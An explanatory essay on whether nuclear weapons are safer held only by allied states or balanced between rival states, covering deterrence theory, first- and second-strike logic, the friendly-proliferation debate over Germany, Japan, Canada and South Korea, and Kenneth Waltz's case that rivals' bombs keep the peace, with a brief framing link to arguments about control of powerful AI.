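# Are nuclear weapons safer in allied hands or balanced between rivals? The debate and its use in arguments about who should control powerful AI

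## Nuclear weapons, deterrence and the question of who holds them

Nuclear weapons are bombs and warheads that release the energy of atomic nuclei. A single one can destroy a city. Nine states have them, and governments and scholars have long disagreed about which states should. One form of the disagreement is whether the world would be safer if only the United States, Britain and France had nuclear weapons, or whether it is safer because Russia and China have them too. People who prefer the first arrangement rely on the three allies having no serious quarrel with each other, while those who prefer the second rely on each side's fear of the other. People now use both arguments in debates about who should control the most powerful AI systems.

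A world with three Western holders is not a realistic plan. When Donald Trump, Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin met in November 2026, they agreed to hold a dialogue on nuclear risks and went no further. Trump said it is very hard for a state with 4,000 nuclear weapons to say it will give up half, according to Cyprus Mail's *Trump dampens hopes of nuclear arms deal with Russia and China* (2026). Whether the weapons are safer in allied hands still matters for the states that might acquire them next. Apart from Iran, the most likely candidates are American allies or partners, according to *Preventing an Era of Nuclear Anarchy*, the report of a task force of scholars and former US officials convened by Harvard's Belfer Center and two other institutions. A government that thinks nuclear weapons are safe in allied hands will treat a South Korean bomb quite differently from one that thinks every new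 bomb is a danger.

### Deterrence, first strike and second strike

Deterrence means preventing an attack by making the attacker expect to lose more than it gains. The Chinese government, for example, says it aims to deter other countries from using or threatening to use nuclear weapons against China. Kristensen and Korda (2026) quote this aim in *World nuclear forces*, a chapter of the yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI).

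Theorists often write the condition for deterrence as an inequality. The attacker holds back if

p × C > q × B

where p is the probability that the defender carries out its threat, C is what that would cost the attacker, q is the probability that the attack achieves its aim, and B is what the attacker would gain. Some invented numbers show why nuclear weapons are peculiar. Suppose a government values a neighbour's province at 10 and thinks it has an 80 per cent chance of taking it, so that the expected gain is 8. If nuclear retaliation would cost it 1,000, then even a 1 per cent chance of retaliation gives an expected cost of 10, and the attack does not pay. All four quantities are the attacker's own estimates, however. A defender with a large arsenal can fail to deter an attacker who thinks the threat is a bluff.

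A first strike is an attack meant to destroy an opponent's nuclear forces before the opponent can use them. A defender left without bombers or missiles cannot carry out a threat to retaliate. Albert Wohlstetter, an analyst at the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, gave the classic illustration in *The Delicate Balance of Terror* (1958). The journalist Richard Rovere had imagined the Russians with ten thousand warheads and a missile for each, and the Americans with ten hydrogen bombs and ten obsolete bombers. Rovere thought that even then only an insane adventurer would attack. Wohlstetter replied that the bombers would probably never take off. Even if they were kept at ten separate sites in very strong shelters, each would have about one chance in a million of surviving the missiles aimed at it.

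The defender therefore needs second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing a first strike. Wohlstetter listed six hurdles that such a force must clear. It must operate stably in peacetime at a bearable cost, survive the attack, receive a decision to retaliate, reach enemy territory, get through the defences there and destroy its targets despite shelters and evacuation. Losses compound from one hurdle to the next, so if a bomber had a four in five chance of clearing each of the last five, only about one bomber in three would clear them all.

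Britain always keeps one of its four missile submarines at sea, so an enemy who destroyed every base in Britain would still have to find that submarine. Kristensen and Korda estimate that it carries about 40 warheads. Even this arrangement is hard to sustain in peacetime. Maintenance delays have reportedly stretched patrols from 60 or 70 days in the 1970s to between 150 and 200 days in recent years, and Kristensen and Korda think the strain may have contributed to accidents and operating errors.

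Extended deterrence is a nuclear state's promise to defend an ally, with its own nuclear weapons if necessary. In his 1961 budget message, which the U.S. Naval Institute (1964) quoted as an authoritative statement of American policy, President Kennedy said that US forces must deter any deliberate attack on the United States "or our allies". The French president, Charles de Gaulle, was unconvinced. *Why America may be triggering a new era of nuclear proliferation* (Panda, 2025) recounts that he asked Kennedy that same year whether the United States would be ready to trade New York for Paris. His doubt was about p. Soviet missiles could reach American cities, so a president who retaliated on behalf of Paris would invite an attack on his own country, and Soviet planners could work that out too.

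### What a friend's weapons do

Very little of this applies between allies. British submarines carry Trident missiles from a pool that Britain shares with the US Navy, and the British warhead is a modified American design. These missiles may deter an enemy, but nobody thinks they are what keeps the United States from attacking Britain. Neither country has anything to gain by attacking the other, so B is already zero or less, and a larger C changes nothing.

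An ally's nuclear arsenal may still help to deter a common enemy. In the Northwood Declaration of July 2025, which was intended for Moscow, Britain and France agreed that they could coordinate their independent nuclear forces and affirmed that any extreme threat to Europe would prompt a response from both.

The two sides therefore have different things to prove. Those who say that nuclear-armed rivals keep the peace have to show that deterrence works, and keeps working under stress. If the case is instead that the weapons are safe among allies, it doesn't need a theory of deterrence between them, but it does need evidence that the allies will stay friendly for at least as long as they have the weapons.

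Four arrangements are worth keeping apart:

| Arrangement | What the weapons can deter | When it has existed |
|---|---|---|
| One holder | Attacks on the holder and its friends; nobody can answer the holder in kind | United States, 1945–1949 |
| Several holders, all allied | Attacks by outsiders; nothing between the holders | Never |
| Two armed rivals | Attacks by each on the other, if both have second-strike capability | United States and Soviet Union, as the only holders, 1949–1952 |
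| Today's mixture | Depends on the pair | In some form since 1952; nine holders since 2006 |

A group of allies has never held all the world's nuclear weapons, because the Soviet Union got the bomb before any American ally did. The Soviet Union ended the American monopoly with its first test in 1949. Britain first tested a weapon in 1952, and France in 1960.

The evidence for an arrangement in which only allies hold nuclear weapons has to be indirect. The years of American monopoly offer some evidence about one-sided possession, but not about how several holders would get on, because there was only one. The United States, Britain and France have got on as nuclear powers since 1960, but they faced a Soviet and then a Russian arsenal throughout. That gave them a reason to stay together that they would not have if they alone had the weapons.

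There is also less historical evidence about a balance between two rivals than people tend to assume. The world had exactly two nuclear powers for only three years. When most writers speak of the Cold War balance, they mean one pair of rivals within a mix of nuclear powers that was already growing.

### The nine holders

Kristensen and Korda count nine nuclear-armed states, with about 12,187 warheads among them in January 2026. Some 2,400 of those were retired weapons awaiting dismantlement. The rest, which the holders could use, break down as follows:

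| State | First test | Usable warheads, January 2026 (estimate) |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 1945 | 3,700 |
| Russia (until 1991 the Soviet Union) | 1949 | 4,400 |
| Britain | 1952 | 225 |
| France | 1960 | 290 |
| China | 1964 | 620 |
| India | 1974 | 190 |
| Pakistan | 1998 | 170 |
| North Korea | 2006 | 60 |
| Israel | Not known | 90 |

Israel has never confirmed or denied that it has nuclear weapons. UA.News' *Researchers estimate Israel's nuclear arsenal at 90 warheads* reports the same figure from the Federation of American Scientists. However, Kristensen worked on both estimates, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks.

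Several states have nuclear weapons on their soil but do not hold them. American forces keep custody of perhaps 100 to 120 US bombs at air bases in Belgium, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Türkiye and possibly Britain. Russia and Belarus say that Russian warheads are in Belarus, although Kristensen and Korda found no conclusive public evidence of this as of January 2026. Iran does not hold nuclear weapons either. The United States and Israel have been at war with it since February 2026, and in Al-Monitor's *Trump says US may need to strike Iran's Pickaxe Mountain* (2026), Trump says that keeping Iran from getting the bomb is an American aim.

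The nine states with nuclear weapons form 36 pairs. By a rough count, six of these pairs are allied, meaning that the two states have a defence treaty or a lasting political partnership. The United States, Britain and France are all in NATO and form three of the six. North Korea has defence treaties with China and Russia, which adds two more. The sixth pair is the United States and Israel, which have no mutual defence treaty but are fighting a war together.

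Another seven pairs are clearly rivals: the United States with Russia, China and North Korea; Russia with Britain and France; and India with Pakistan and China. According to SIPRI's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026), India increasingly concentrates on missiles that can reach targets throughout China, while its planning still covers Pakistan.

The other 23 pairs are neither allies nor rivals, or are hard to classify. France and Pakistan have no alliance and no particular quarrel. China and Russia work together closely, but neither has promised to fight for the other. Even the clear cases are less settled than a list suggests. The Associated Press report in CBN's *Nuclear Arms and Ending Wars in Iran and Ukraine Top the Agenda* describes Xi and Putin as two of America's leading rivals, but later quotes Trump calling Putin "my friend". Panda finds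 that leaders and voters from Warsaw to Seoul doubt whether the United States would still defend them.

### Three positions, and what "safer" means

Opinion about the best arrangement divides roughly three ways.

- Nuclear weapons are safest when only states on the same side have them, because allies have no reason to use them on one another.
- Nuclear weapons keep the peace best when opponents both have them, because each then fears the other's reply.
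- Every further holder adds danger, whether friend or rival, because each brings new chances of miscalculation, theft and use.

A person can consistently hold more than one of these views, for example by thinking the balance between Russia and the United States is fairly stable while opposing the acquisition of nuclear weapons by a tenth state. The Belfer Center task force is close to that position. It opposes acquisition by any state, "friend or foe", but accepts arsenals of the size needed to deter critical threats. Supporters of allied possession would agree with the task force about Iran but might disagree about South Korea.

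These claims cannot be tested until it is clear whose safety is meant. Some of the task force's reasons concern US interests, such as its objection that new nuclear states would reduce US power and influence and limit US freedom of action. A government that fears an American attack could consider itself safer with those limits in place. Other reasons the task force gives, such as a higher risk of nuclear use and more chances for terrorists to obtain a weapon, apply to nearly everyone.

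The answers differ widely in the case of Iran. Trump has said that the Iranians would use a nuclear weapon if they had one. The task force thought that hardliners in Tehran had probably used the American and Israeli strikes of June 2025 to argue that only nuclear weapons could protect their government.

It also has to be clear which danger people would be safer from: nuclear war, conventional war or domination. A war is nuclear if anyone uses nuclear weapons and conventional if nobody does, though a conventional war can still kill millions. Domination means that one side can impose its terms on others because they cannot resist, and it need not involve any fighting.

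An arrangement can protect well against one of these dangers and badly against another. If there is a single holder, there can be no nuclear exchange, because nobody can fire back, but the holder can still use its weapons. The only wartime use so far came in August 1945, when the United States alone had the bomb. Everyone outside the holder's circle also risks being dominated. A balance between rivals makes it much harder for either to dominate the other, but it carries some chance of a war in which both fire. Two people could agree on every fact about these arrangements and still choose differently, because one fears nuclear war most and the other fears subjection.

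It is harder to say which side of the debate conventional wars support. Global Issues' *Amid Rising Military Tension in War Zones, World's Nuclear Powers are Modernizing* (2026) lists the current conflicts in which only one side has nuclear weapons: Russia against Ukraine, the United States against Iran, and Israel against the Palestinians and Lebanon. Advocates of balance will cite that list. But India and Pakistan both have nuclear weapons, and in May 2025 India attacked Pakistani air and missile bases that probably have nuclear roles. Both governments then took steps to avoid escalation. SIPRI's director, Karim Haggag, cites the outbreak of that conflict as a challenge to the logic of deterrence, though someone concerned only with nuclear war could cite it as a success for deterrence.

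## The case that nuclear weapons are safer in allied hands

People who favor nuclear weapons in allied hands usually want more American allies to have them, or would at least tolerate it, even while Russia and China keep theirs. Specialists call it friendly proliferation when allies of a nuclear state acquire nuclear weapons with that state's help or consent.

The weak version of the case is that an ally's bomb is less dangerous than a rival's. The strong version is that new allied bombs would make the world safer than it is now. One can easily accept the weak version and reject the strong one, since a Japanese warhead could be much less worrying than a North Korean one and still be worse than no warhead.

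Unlike the weak claim, the strong one requires deterrence to work. A German or Japanese bomb makes anyone safer only if it deters Russia or China from attacking, so anyone who makes the strong claim already accepts much of the theory behind a balance between rivals. After the American retreat from Afghanistan, the Hoover Institution published a commentary that makes this condition explicit by saying that a more nuclear world would be safer if it curbed Chinese and Russian adventurism.

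### Separate centres of decision

In the 1950s, as Britain and France built their own nuclear forces within the Western alliance, theorists such as Thomas Schelling and Albert Wohlstetter debated what difference this made. *Friendly Proliferation* (Chevreuil 2026), a study for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), traces the idea of separate centres of decision to these debates. The idea is that an attacker facing three independent nuclear commands has to predict what three governments will do instead of one, and a mistake about any of them could be fatal.

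Suppose Moscow thinks that each of three allied governments has a 20 per cent chance of retaliating. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one retaliates is about 49 per cent (1 − 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8). But allies share intelligence, consult each other and fear the same things. If all three would always make the same choice, the chance of retaliation falls back to 20 per cent. Separate arsenals therefore add most to deterrence when the allies coordinate least, but Dalton (2026), in *“Friendly” Nuclear Proliferation and its Discontents*, expects that the United States and its nuclear-armed allies would have to coordinate their targeting and decisions on use more closely than they do now.

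A country's threat to defend itself is easier to believe than a distant ally's promise to defend it. De Gaulle doubted that an American president would trade New York for Paris, but nobody had much reason to doubt that a French president would retaliate for an attack on Paris. An ally's own nuclear weapons therefore make retaliation seem more likely to an attacker, though usually less destructive, because new nuclear states have small arsenals.

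Suppose American retaliation would do 1,000 units of damage to an attacker, and the attacker thinks it 5 per cent likely. The expected damage is 50. An ally's smaller force might do 200 units of damage with a likelihood of 60 per cent, so the expected damage is 120. Together the two threats come to 170, and if the Americans withdrew, the attacker would still face 120, more than the original 50. But if a first strike could destroy most of the ally's weapons, so that its retaliation would do only 50 units of damage, the expected damage would fall to 30. An ally that gave up American protection for such a force would be less safe than before. Replacing American protection therefore requires second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate after a first strike, which takes years to build.

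### Arming Canada, Germany and Japan

Graefrath and Raymond (2025), two University of Oklahoma professors, argue in the Foreign Affairs essay *America's Allies Should Go Nuclear* that the United States should encourage Canada, Germany and Japan to build nuclear weapons. They want it to continue opposing nuclear weapons for adversaries and unreliable states.

Graefrath and Raymond's requirements for a trustworthy holder are clear enough, though they don't set out a formal test. It should be an ally with stable politics and a record of rational policymaking, and it must be competent enough to keep its weapons away from terrorists and rogue states. It needs a professional military under firm civilian control, which they think makes accidents and runaway escalation unlikely. It should also be committed to international rules, above all the rule against conquest. They argue that weapons held by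 defenders of the existing order make that order stronger. In their view, the common worry that a nuclear state can prey on its neighbours because nobody dares to stop it is justified for some states but not others.

They also consider location. They think South Korea would be a safe custodian, but they prefer Japan because it is an archipelago and is not in a frozen conflict with a nuclear-armed neighbour.

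Their European case centres on Germany. They argue that British and French nuclear forces are not enough for Europeans to defend themselves, as Washington wants. A German deterrent would insure the country against a sudden American withdrawal while it rebuilds its army, which will take a long time. A Japanese bomb would contain China by protecting Japan and by allowing Japan to make a nuclear promise to the rest of East Asia that Beijing would find more believable than an American one. A Canadian bomb would make the United States less likely to have to defend its neighbour. It would also give Canada a way to meet NATO's spending target of 5 per cent of GDP and to cope with a United States it can no longer rely on.

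Graefrath and Raymond say all three countries could build the weapons themselves, but would need American diplomatic cover and advice on keeping the weapons under control. They would also have to withdraw from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1970, in which they promised not to acquire the bomb. To reassure others, they should consider promising never to use nuclear weapons first, at least while American protection lasts.

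It is hard to dispute that Canada would guard a warhead better than most governments. Graefrath and Raymond are less persuasive when they argue that if Kim Jong Un can be prudent with nuclear weapons, leaders in Ottawa, Berlin and Tokyo surely can. If even Kim is prudent, the character of the holder matters less than the rest of their essay suggests, which supports the view that rivals can safely have the bomb too.

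The Japanese promise to East Asia has a similar weakness. Japan is closer to Taiwan than the United States is and has more to lose if China dominates the region. But it is also easier to destroy, so Beijing could doubt that a Japanese prime minister would risk Tokyo to defend Taipei. While its army is weak, Germany would most need the threat of a nuclear response to a conventional invasion, and a promise never to fire first would remove that threat. Germany would have to drop the promise just as the Americans left, when everyone was already nervous.

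The rivals would also respond. *The Return of Nuclear Proliferation* (Jacobin, 2025) objects that the essay understates how ready they are to answer in kind. If Russia and China add warheads or lower their threshold for using them, some of the extra deterrence disappears.

### Colby and the balance against China

Elbridge Colby, now the Pentagon's policy chief, reached a more limited conclusion in 2014, when he worked at a think tank. *Choose Geopolitics Over Nonproliferation*, his essay for The National Interest, was a reply to David Santoro, who had argued that Washington should end its alliance with Japan or South Korea if either sought nuclear weapons. Colby thought this would be a terrible trade. The two countries host most of the American bases in the region, and the United States needs them to balance China. They would probably seek nuclear weapons only if China or North Korea became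 more threatening, so Washington would be ending an alliance just as the danger rose.

He also doubted that opposition would succeed. The United States had forced South Korea to stop a weapons programme in the 1970s, but South Korea had since become one of the world's largest economies and was much harder to pressure. And he thought proliferation could be tolerable, since Britain and France had acquired nuclear weapons without disaster and American presidents had lived with Israel's presumed arsenal.

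All of this supports only the weak claim. Colby wrote that the world is almost certainly better off with fewer nuclear states, and he explicitly disagreed with Kenneth Waltz, the political scientist who argued that the spread of the bomb could be stabilising. He wanted Washington to oppose a Japanese or South Korean programme in almost every case, but not to break the alliance over it. He applied the same priorities in 2021, when the United States agreed to help Australia get nuclear-powered submarines that run on weapons-grade fuel. If nonproliferation had to come second, he said, "that's the right call". The Marathon Initiative's *Elbridge Colby Quoted in The New York Times* (2021) reproduces the remark.

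In office, Elbridge Colby has rejected the idea of allies having their own nuclear weapons. Asked in March 2026 what he would do if Germany, Poland or the Scandinavian countries wanted them, he replied that the United States would "at a minimum strenuously oppose it", according to the transcript in the Council on Foreign Relations' *A Conversation With Elbridge Colby*. Defense Daily's *Colby: Arms Control Must Evolve Beyond Treaties* reports that he has also called preventing further proliferation the administration's priority.

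This is less of a reversal than it looks. The question in March was about Europe, and he had made the case for allied bombs in Asia but never in Europe. He also did not say whether Washington would end an alliance to stop an ally from getting the bomb. The administration's latest National Security Strategy and National Defense Strategy do not mention the subject either. Sokolski (2026), in *America needs a nuclear nonproliferation policy … again*, finds the omission disappointing but hardly surprising.

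### What American experts make of the idea

Chevreuil interviewed 42 people at American think tanks and universities. Forty of them said friendly proliferation often comes up in their circles. She asked what the outlook on it was there, and sorted the answers as follows:

| Outlook reported | Experts |
|---|---|
| Negative | 21 |
| Mixed or trending positive | 15 |
| Explicitly positive | 4 |
| Not discussed | 2 |

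The question was about views in the interviewees' circles, so the answers are not an exact count of their own opinions. An expert who fears a South Korean bomb could truthfully report that colleagues are becoming more open to it. The middle group also includes people who called friendly proliferation inevitable without necessarily wanting it. With only 42 interviews, the study is better evidence of which arguments experts are hearing and making than of how many experts hold each view.

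Who is open to the idea may matter more than how many people are. Chevreuil found that the more people knew about proliferation and its technical, financial and political consequences, the less they favoured it. Specialists in grand strategy or in particular regions were more curious. Politically, those open to the idea were mostly either conservatives who call themselves realists or "restrainers", who want fewer American commitments abroad. The nuclear specialists know more about accidents and control of the weapons, but they may also be attached to the treaties they have spent their careers defending, as some of the advocates complain.

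The interviewees did not agree on what friendly proliferation would be. Chevreuil found three models, which differ in whether they create a new centre of decision:

| Model | Experts who offered it | What the ally would have | A new centre of decision? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own arsenal | 32 | Its own nuclear material, weapons and delivery systems | Yes |
| Nuclear latency | 5 | A civilian or dual-use programme that could produce a bomb within months | Only once it builds one |
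| Wider nuclear sharing | 4 | More control over American tactical weapons, or the weapons themselves | Only if it can fire without American consent |

Washington could help an ally, as it secretly helped France in the 1970s, or it could quietly accept the ally's efforts. Thirty of the 42 thought a formal change in American policy highly unlikely. Seven thought quiet acceptance increasingly plausible, and five thought it could come in the long run or after a shock such as a crisis over Taiwan.

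### Where the allied debates stand

No American ally has announced a nuclear weapons programme, but several are publicly debating whether to start one. Dalton lists Germany, Japan, Poland, South Korea, Sweden and Ukraine. Ukraine is an American partner but has no defence treaty with the United States.

The biggest change in Europe so far is a French offer. On 2 March 2026 President Emmanuel Macron said that France would build more warheads and extend what he calls forward deterrence to its European partners. The French president alone would still decide whether to use the weapons, according to *US Would "Firmly Oppose" European Nuclear Weapons* (2026), a report by the Romanian site caleaeuropeana.ro. Macron named Britain, Germany, Poland, the Netherlands, Belgium, Greece, Sweden and Denmark as participants, according to *Pentagon Has No Data on EU Plans for Its Own Nuclear Arsenal*, from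 the Russian portal Mail.ru. The plan therefore covers more territory without giving another government the power to use nuclear weapons. It also raises de Gaulle's question again, this time about whether France would risk Paris to defend an ally. Colby has said that France designed its deterrent to defend France, and that changing a declaration is easier than making a distant promise credible.

Germany has gone furthest in nuclear cooperation with France. The two governments set up a nuclear coordination group in March and reached a nuclear deal in July. South China Morning Post's *France and Germany reach nuclear deal as Europe builds up defences* (2026) describes the deal as part of a wider European build-up. Germany will join French nuclear exercises but will get no missiles, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Germany Goes under Macron's Nuclear Umbrella but Will Not Get Missiles* (2026). Höller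 (2026), in *Backed by France, Macron sees Germany as nuclear-deterrence ‘vanguard’ in Europe*, reports that a French Rafale jet able to carry nuclear weapons has also spent time at the German air base of Nörvenich. So far, Germany is seeking a second protector rather than its own nuclear weapons.

Polish leaders talk more freely about nuclear weapons. Prime Minister Donald Tusk said in 2025 that Poland would be safer with its own arsenal, and in March 2026 he confirmed talks with France and spoke of preparing to act as autonomously as possible. President Karol Nawrocki, his political opponent, also wants Poland to seek a nuclear deterrent, but Nawrocki's chief foreign-policy adviser would rather share American weapons than rely on French ones. The foreign minister, Radosław Sikorski, told politicians to stop grandstanding on the subject, according to Notes from Poland's *US would oppose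 independent European nuclear programmes including in Poland* (2026).

Japanese Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi hinted in November 2025 at revisiting the country's three non-nuclear principles, under which it will not possess, produce or admit nuclear weapons. A month later an unnamed government adviser reportedly said that Japan should have nuclear weapons. Takaichi then reaffirmed the principles, and the Japanese debate has mostly been about sharing American weapons. Montgomery and Yoshihara (2026) describe these events in *Friendly Proliferation and the Future of the Japan-US Alliance*. They also describe much stronger demand in South Korea, where as of June 2026 a large majority of the public, many conservative politicians and a significant minority of the strategic elite support a national bomb.

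In October 2025 the United States agreed to cooperate with Seoul on nuclear-powered submarines, which may relieve the pressure or add to it. Fourteen of Chevreuil's interviewees saw the deal as a way to curb South Korea's weapons ambitions, while nine thought it risked opening a route to the bomb.

### Foster's objection

William Foster, director of the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, argued in a 1965 article that Dalton quotes that the case for allied bombs relied on two "implausible and inconsistent" assumptions. The first was that Washington could control who got the weapons, and the second was that a country with worldwide commitments could stay out of conflicts in which those weapons mattered.

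Foster disagreed with Pierre Gallois, a retired French general who thought the United States must either help Asian countries acquire a small nuclear capability or station its own soldiers around China indefinitely. Foster answered in Time's *Nuclear Proliferation* (1965) that the United States could stay out of other countries' nuclear wars only by giving up its commitments everywhere.

The two assumptions also conflict. Washington needs influence over all other countries to limit nuclear weapons to a chosen few, and it gets much of that influence by protecting those countries. But it would have to protect its friends less to stay out of their nuclear crises.

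Graefrath and Raymond reply that the bomb spreads mainly between neighboring rivals, as it did from India to Pakistan, so a Canadian bomb would not lead Mexico to build one. Britain and France, which would have the most reason to worry about a German bomb, already have their own. They suggest nuclear sharing for Poland, and they expect South Korea's ties to the American security system to reduce its incentive to follow Japan, although they admit that it might still do so. But both remedies depend on outside protection, and their plan is meant to let the United States provide less of it, so Foster's charge of inconsistency still seems right on this point.

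The historical record supports the advocates less than it first appears to. Colby pointed out that no other European state followed Britain and France in going nuclear, but he conceded that this was largely because the United States worked to prevent it, particularly in Germany. Washington limited the spread by opposing the next country that might have armed. That would be harder after sponsoring three new nuclear states, and many more could follow. Perhaps 40 more countries are advanced enough to build the bomb, many of them American allies or partners, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Don’t Let American Allies Go Nuclear*. Montgomery and Yoshihara think Japanese leaders would find it intolerable to be the only non-nuclear power in Northeast Asia if South Korea armed, so the order in which the two went nuclear might not matter much.

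Montgomery and Yoshihara distinguish proliferation managed by the United States from unmanaged proliferation. If Washington stood aside while Japan built a bomb, China would have years to stop it through trade restrictions, sabotage, pressure around disputed islands or, at the extreme, a preventive attack with missiles that can reach all of Japan. Japan would remain exposed even after building its first warheads, because China's arsenal would be far larger. Dalton estimates that the most dangerous period would end when Japan had a survivable arsenal of perhaps 100 weapons or more. If Washington managed the process, it would have to guard Japan throughout, supply technology and perhaps strengthen its own nuclear guarantee. Several of Chevreuil's interviewees expected this protection to last at least a decade and to cost more than the present arrangement.

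An advocate can answer that a dangerous decade is still better than an open-ended commitment. Doug Bandow argues in the Cato Institute's *America Should Consider Friendly Nuclear Proliferation* that the existing nuclear umbrella already commits Americans to risk thousands or millions of lives for modest interests. Graefrath and Raymond add that influence over allies is only a means of preventing one state from dominating Europe or East Asia, so it is worth giving some up if German and Japanese weapons achieve the same end. These arguments work only if the United States leaves once its allies are armed. Dalton thinks it would remain entangled as long as it kept alliances in any form, and that more nuclear-armed allies could mean more nuclear crises.

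France already has a version of this problem. In November 2026 it was pressing Germany to agree on rules for new German missiles that could strike deep inside Russia, according to Report's *France pressures Germany to clarify rules for long-range missile use* (2026), which cites the Financial Times. French officials fear that Moscow would hold Paris responsible for what its partners did under forward deterrence. Davar's *France Demands That Germany Coordinate Its Policy on Strikes Deep in Russia* (2026) reports that one person involved told the Financial Times that if you invite someone into your house, you are responsible if he sets fire to it. The missiles are conventional and Germany has no bomb, so an ally's decisions can put its protector at risk without any proliferation. That supports Foster's view that protectors get drawn in. It also gives the advocates a better answer than they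 had in 1965, because some of the danger he attributed to allied bombs exists in the alliance even without them.

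## The case that nuclear weapons are safest when rivals both hold them

Graefrath and Raymond would choose nuclear states by their character, but Kenneth Waltz argued in *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons* (1981) that character matters much less than most people suppose. He thought almost any government would become careful if a nuclear-armed opponent could destroy its main cities in a day. In a 2007 debate with the political scientist Scott Sagan, published as *A nuclear Iran*, he said flatly that it doesn't matter who has nuclear weapons. He argued that Britain had been cautious with them, and so had China during the chaos of the Cultural Revolution.

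### How the argument runs

States have no world government to protect them, so each has to look after its own security, and rulers want their states to survive. Waltz inferred that the more a state expects to lose by a war, the less likely it is to start one. Few would dispute this, but it doesn't explain why leaders have so often started wars that ruined them.

He answered that conventional wars are hard to predict and tempting to gamble on. In 1914 Germany and France both hoped to win, though both thought their forces were about equal. Japan's plan in 1941 depended on Germany beating the Soviet Union and on the Americans losing heart after a year or two. Leaders could tell themselves that any defeat would be far off and do only limited damage.

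The damage from a nuclear war is much easier to foresee than the damage from a conventional one. A government only has to know that some of the other side's warheads could reach its cities, not whose army is better or which allies will turn up. Whether it would lose two cities or ten makes little difference to its decision. Waltz thought a country could sensibly start a conventional war if it would probably win, but would have to be sure of winning before it attacked a nuclear-armed rival.

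If that is right, a small force is enough to deter a rival. Robert McNamara, the American defence secretary for most of the 1960s, thought that deterring the Soviet Union meant being able to destroy at least a fifth of its population and half of its industry. Waltz called such estimates absurdly high. He asked whether Libya would try to destroy Israel's nuclear weapons if two of them might survive and fall on Tripoli and Benghazi. An analyst argued in 1979 that China's 120 to 160 missiles and 80 obsolete bombers might not deter Moscow, which had probably located virtually all of them. Waltz replied that locating virtually all of them was not good enough, because the few that got through could destroy Vladivostok or even Moscow.

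An attacker might still hope that its victim would see no point in retaliating once deterrence had failed. Waltz conceded that retaliation might be irrational by then, but thought no attacker could count on the victim seeing it that way. Besides, people usually care more about keeping their own territory than others care about taking it.

The last point also means that the weapons protect only what is plainly a country's own, and perhaps a few other interests that everyone knows are vital to it. Waltz did not expect Israeli nuclear weapons to protect the West Bank, because nobody would believe that Israel would risk destruction to keep it. He also accepted that nuclear powers would go on fighting in places like Vietnam, where neither superpower had a vital interest.

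### Three conditions and a slow spread

Waltz set three conditions for a nuclear force that deters safely. It must at least appear able to survive an attack and strike back. Its survival must not depend on firing early in response to what may be a false alarm. And its weapons must be secure against accidental or unauthorized use.

He thought most states could manage this. Warheads are fairly small, so a government can hide them and move them around. A minor power might have ten real weapons and ten dummies, and let its enemies suspect it has more. Scattering weapons makes them harder to control, but he thought this was mainly a problem for countries with thousands of them. Sagan answered in the 2007 debate that imperfect people in imperfect organisations manage the weapons, whatever the state as a whole would want.

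Waltz thought gradual spread was better than no spread, and better than rapid spread because states need time to learn to live with the weapons. He thought Washington should sometimes press a country to stop and sometimes quietly let it go ahead. In 1981 he counted seven nuclear states, including Israel and India, and expected there would someday be ten, twelve or eighteen. There are nine now, so the weapons have spread at least as slowly as he wanted, though governments that disagreed with him worked hard to slow the spread.

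### When a rival's weapons change the decision

The logic is easier to check with numbers. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, gives a simple condition for a nuclear first strike, mainly to contrast it with the race to build powerful AI. Let V be what a state would gain by disarming its rival, D the damage it would suffer from retaliation, I the cost of acting at all, and p the chance that the strike succeeds. Tan assumes that a state that waits survives and keeps what it has, so waiting is worth about zero. The strike is worth more than that if

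pV − (1 − p)D − I > 0

which is the same as

V > (I + (1 − p)D) / p

The gain has to exceed the right-hand side. The table below gives this threshold for I = 1, first for an opponent that cannot retaliate (D = 0) and then for one that can (D = 100).

| Chance that the strike succeeds (p) | Threshold if the opponent cannot retaliate | Threshold if it can |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 | 910 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 102 |
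| 0.9 | 1.1 | 12 |

The opponent's weapons change the decision only when V is between the two thresholds. If p is 0.5, a state that would gain 50 by attacking will attack an opponent only if it is unarmed. A state that would gain nothing won't attack in either case, so Waltz's argument applies only to opponents. The argument also counts against a world in which only allies have the bomb, because anyone who fell out with those allies would be unarmed. Waltz said in 2007 that no country could deter the United States with conventional forces.

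The threshold falls steeply as p rises, which is why survivable forces matter so much. If a state's weapons are so exposed that p is 0.9, being able to do ten times as much damage would raise the attacker's threshold from 12 to 112. Hiding the existing weapons well enough to bring p down to 0.5 would raise the threshold almost as much, to 102, and would probably cost much less.

A small new arsenal may invite attack for the same reason. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, according to Waltz, American air commanders promised that a strike would destroy 90 per cent of the Soviet missiles on the island but would not guarantee all of them. Suppose an attacker has a 90 per cent chance of destroying each weapon, independently of the others. The chance of destroying the whole arsenal is 90 per cent for one weapon, 73 per cent for three, 35 per cent for ten and 12 per cent for twenty. With D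 still at 100, the thresholds are about 12, 39, 190 and 731. Twenty weapons are therefore far safer to own than one. The calculation slightly overstates the defender's safety, however, because an attacker with a well-placed spy might find all twenty.

Tan's assumption that waiting is worth zero suits a calm period better than a crisis. If a government thinks its rival is about to strike, waiting carries an expected loss, which is subtracted from the fraction's numerator. With p at 0.5, an expected loss of 40 lowers the threshold from 102 to 22. If the expected loss exceeds 51, striking first is the better choice even if disarming the rival brings no gain. Two rivals with vulnerable forces can push each other into this position without either wanting a war. Waltz recognised this danger, so he insisted on forces that can survive an attack.

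### An Iranian bomb

Three decades later, Waltz (2012) applied the argument to the Middle East in *Why Iran Should Get the Bomb*. In his view, the dispute over Iran's nuclear programme could end with Iran giving the programme up, stopping just short of a weapon, or testing one. He thought a test would probably be the best result.

In his view, the trouble came from Israel's regional nuclear monopoly, which Israel had protected by bombing reactors in Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007. Each success gave Israel's enemies another reason to want a deterrent. If Iran stopped just short of building a weapon, Israel would fear it less than a nuclear-armed Iran and would carry on with sabotage and assassination. He thought only an actual Iranian bomb would deter both sides from attacking each other.

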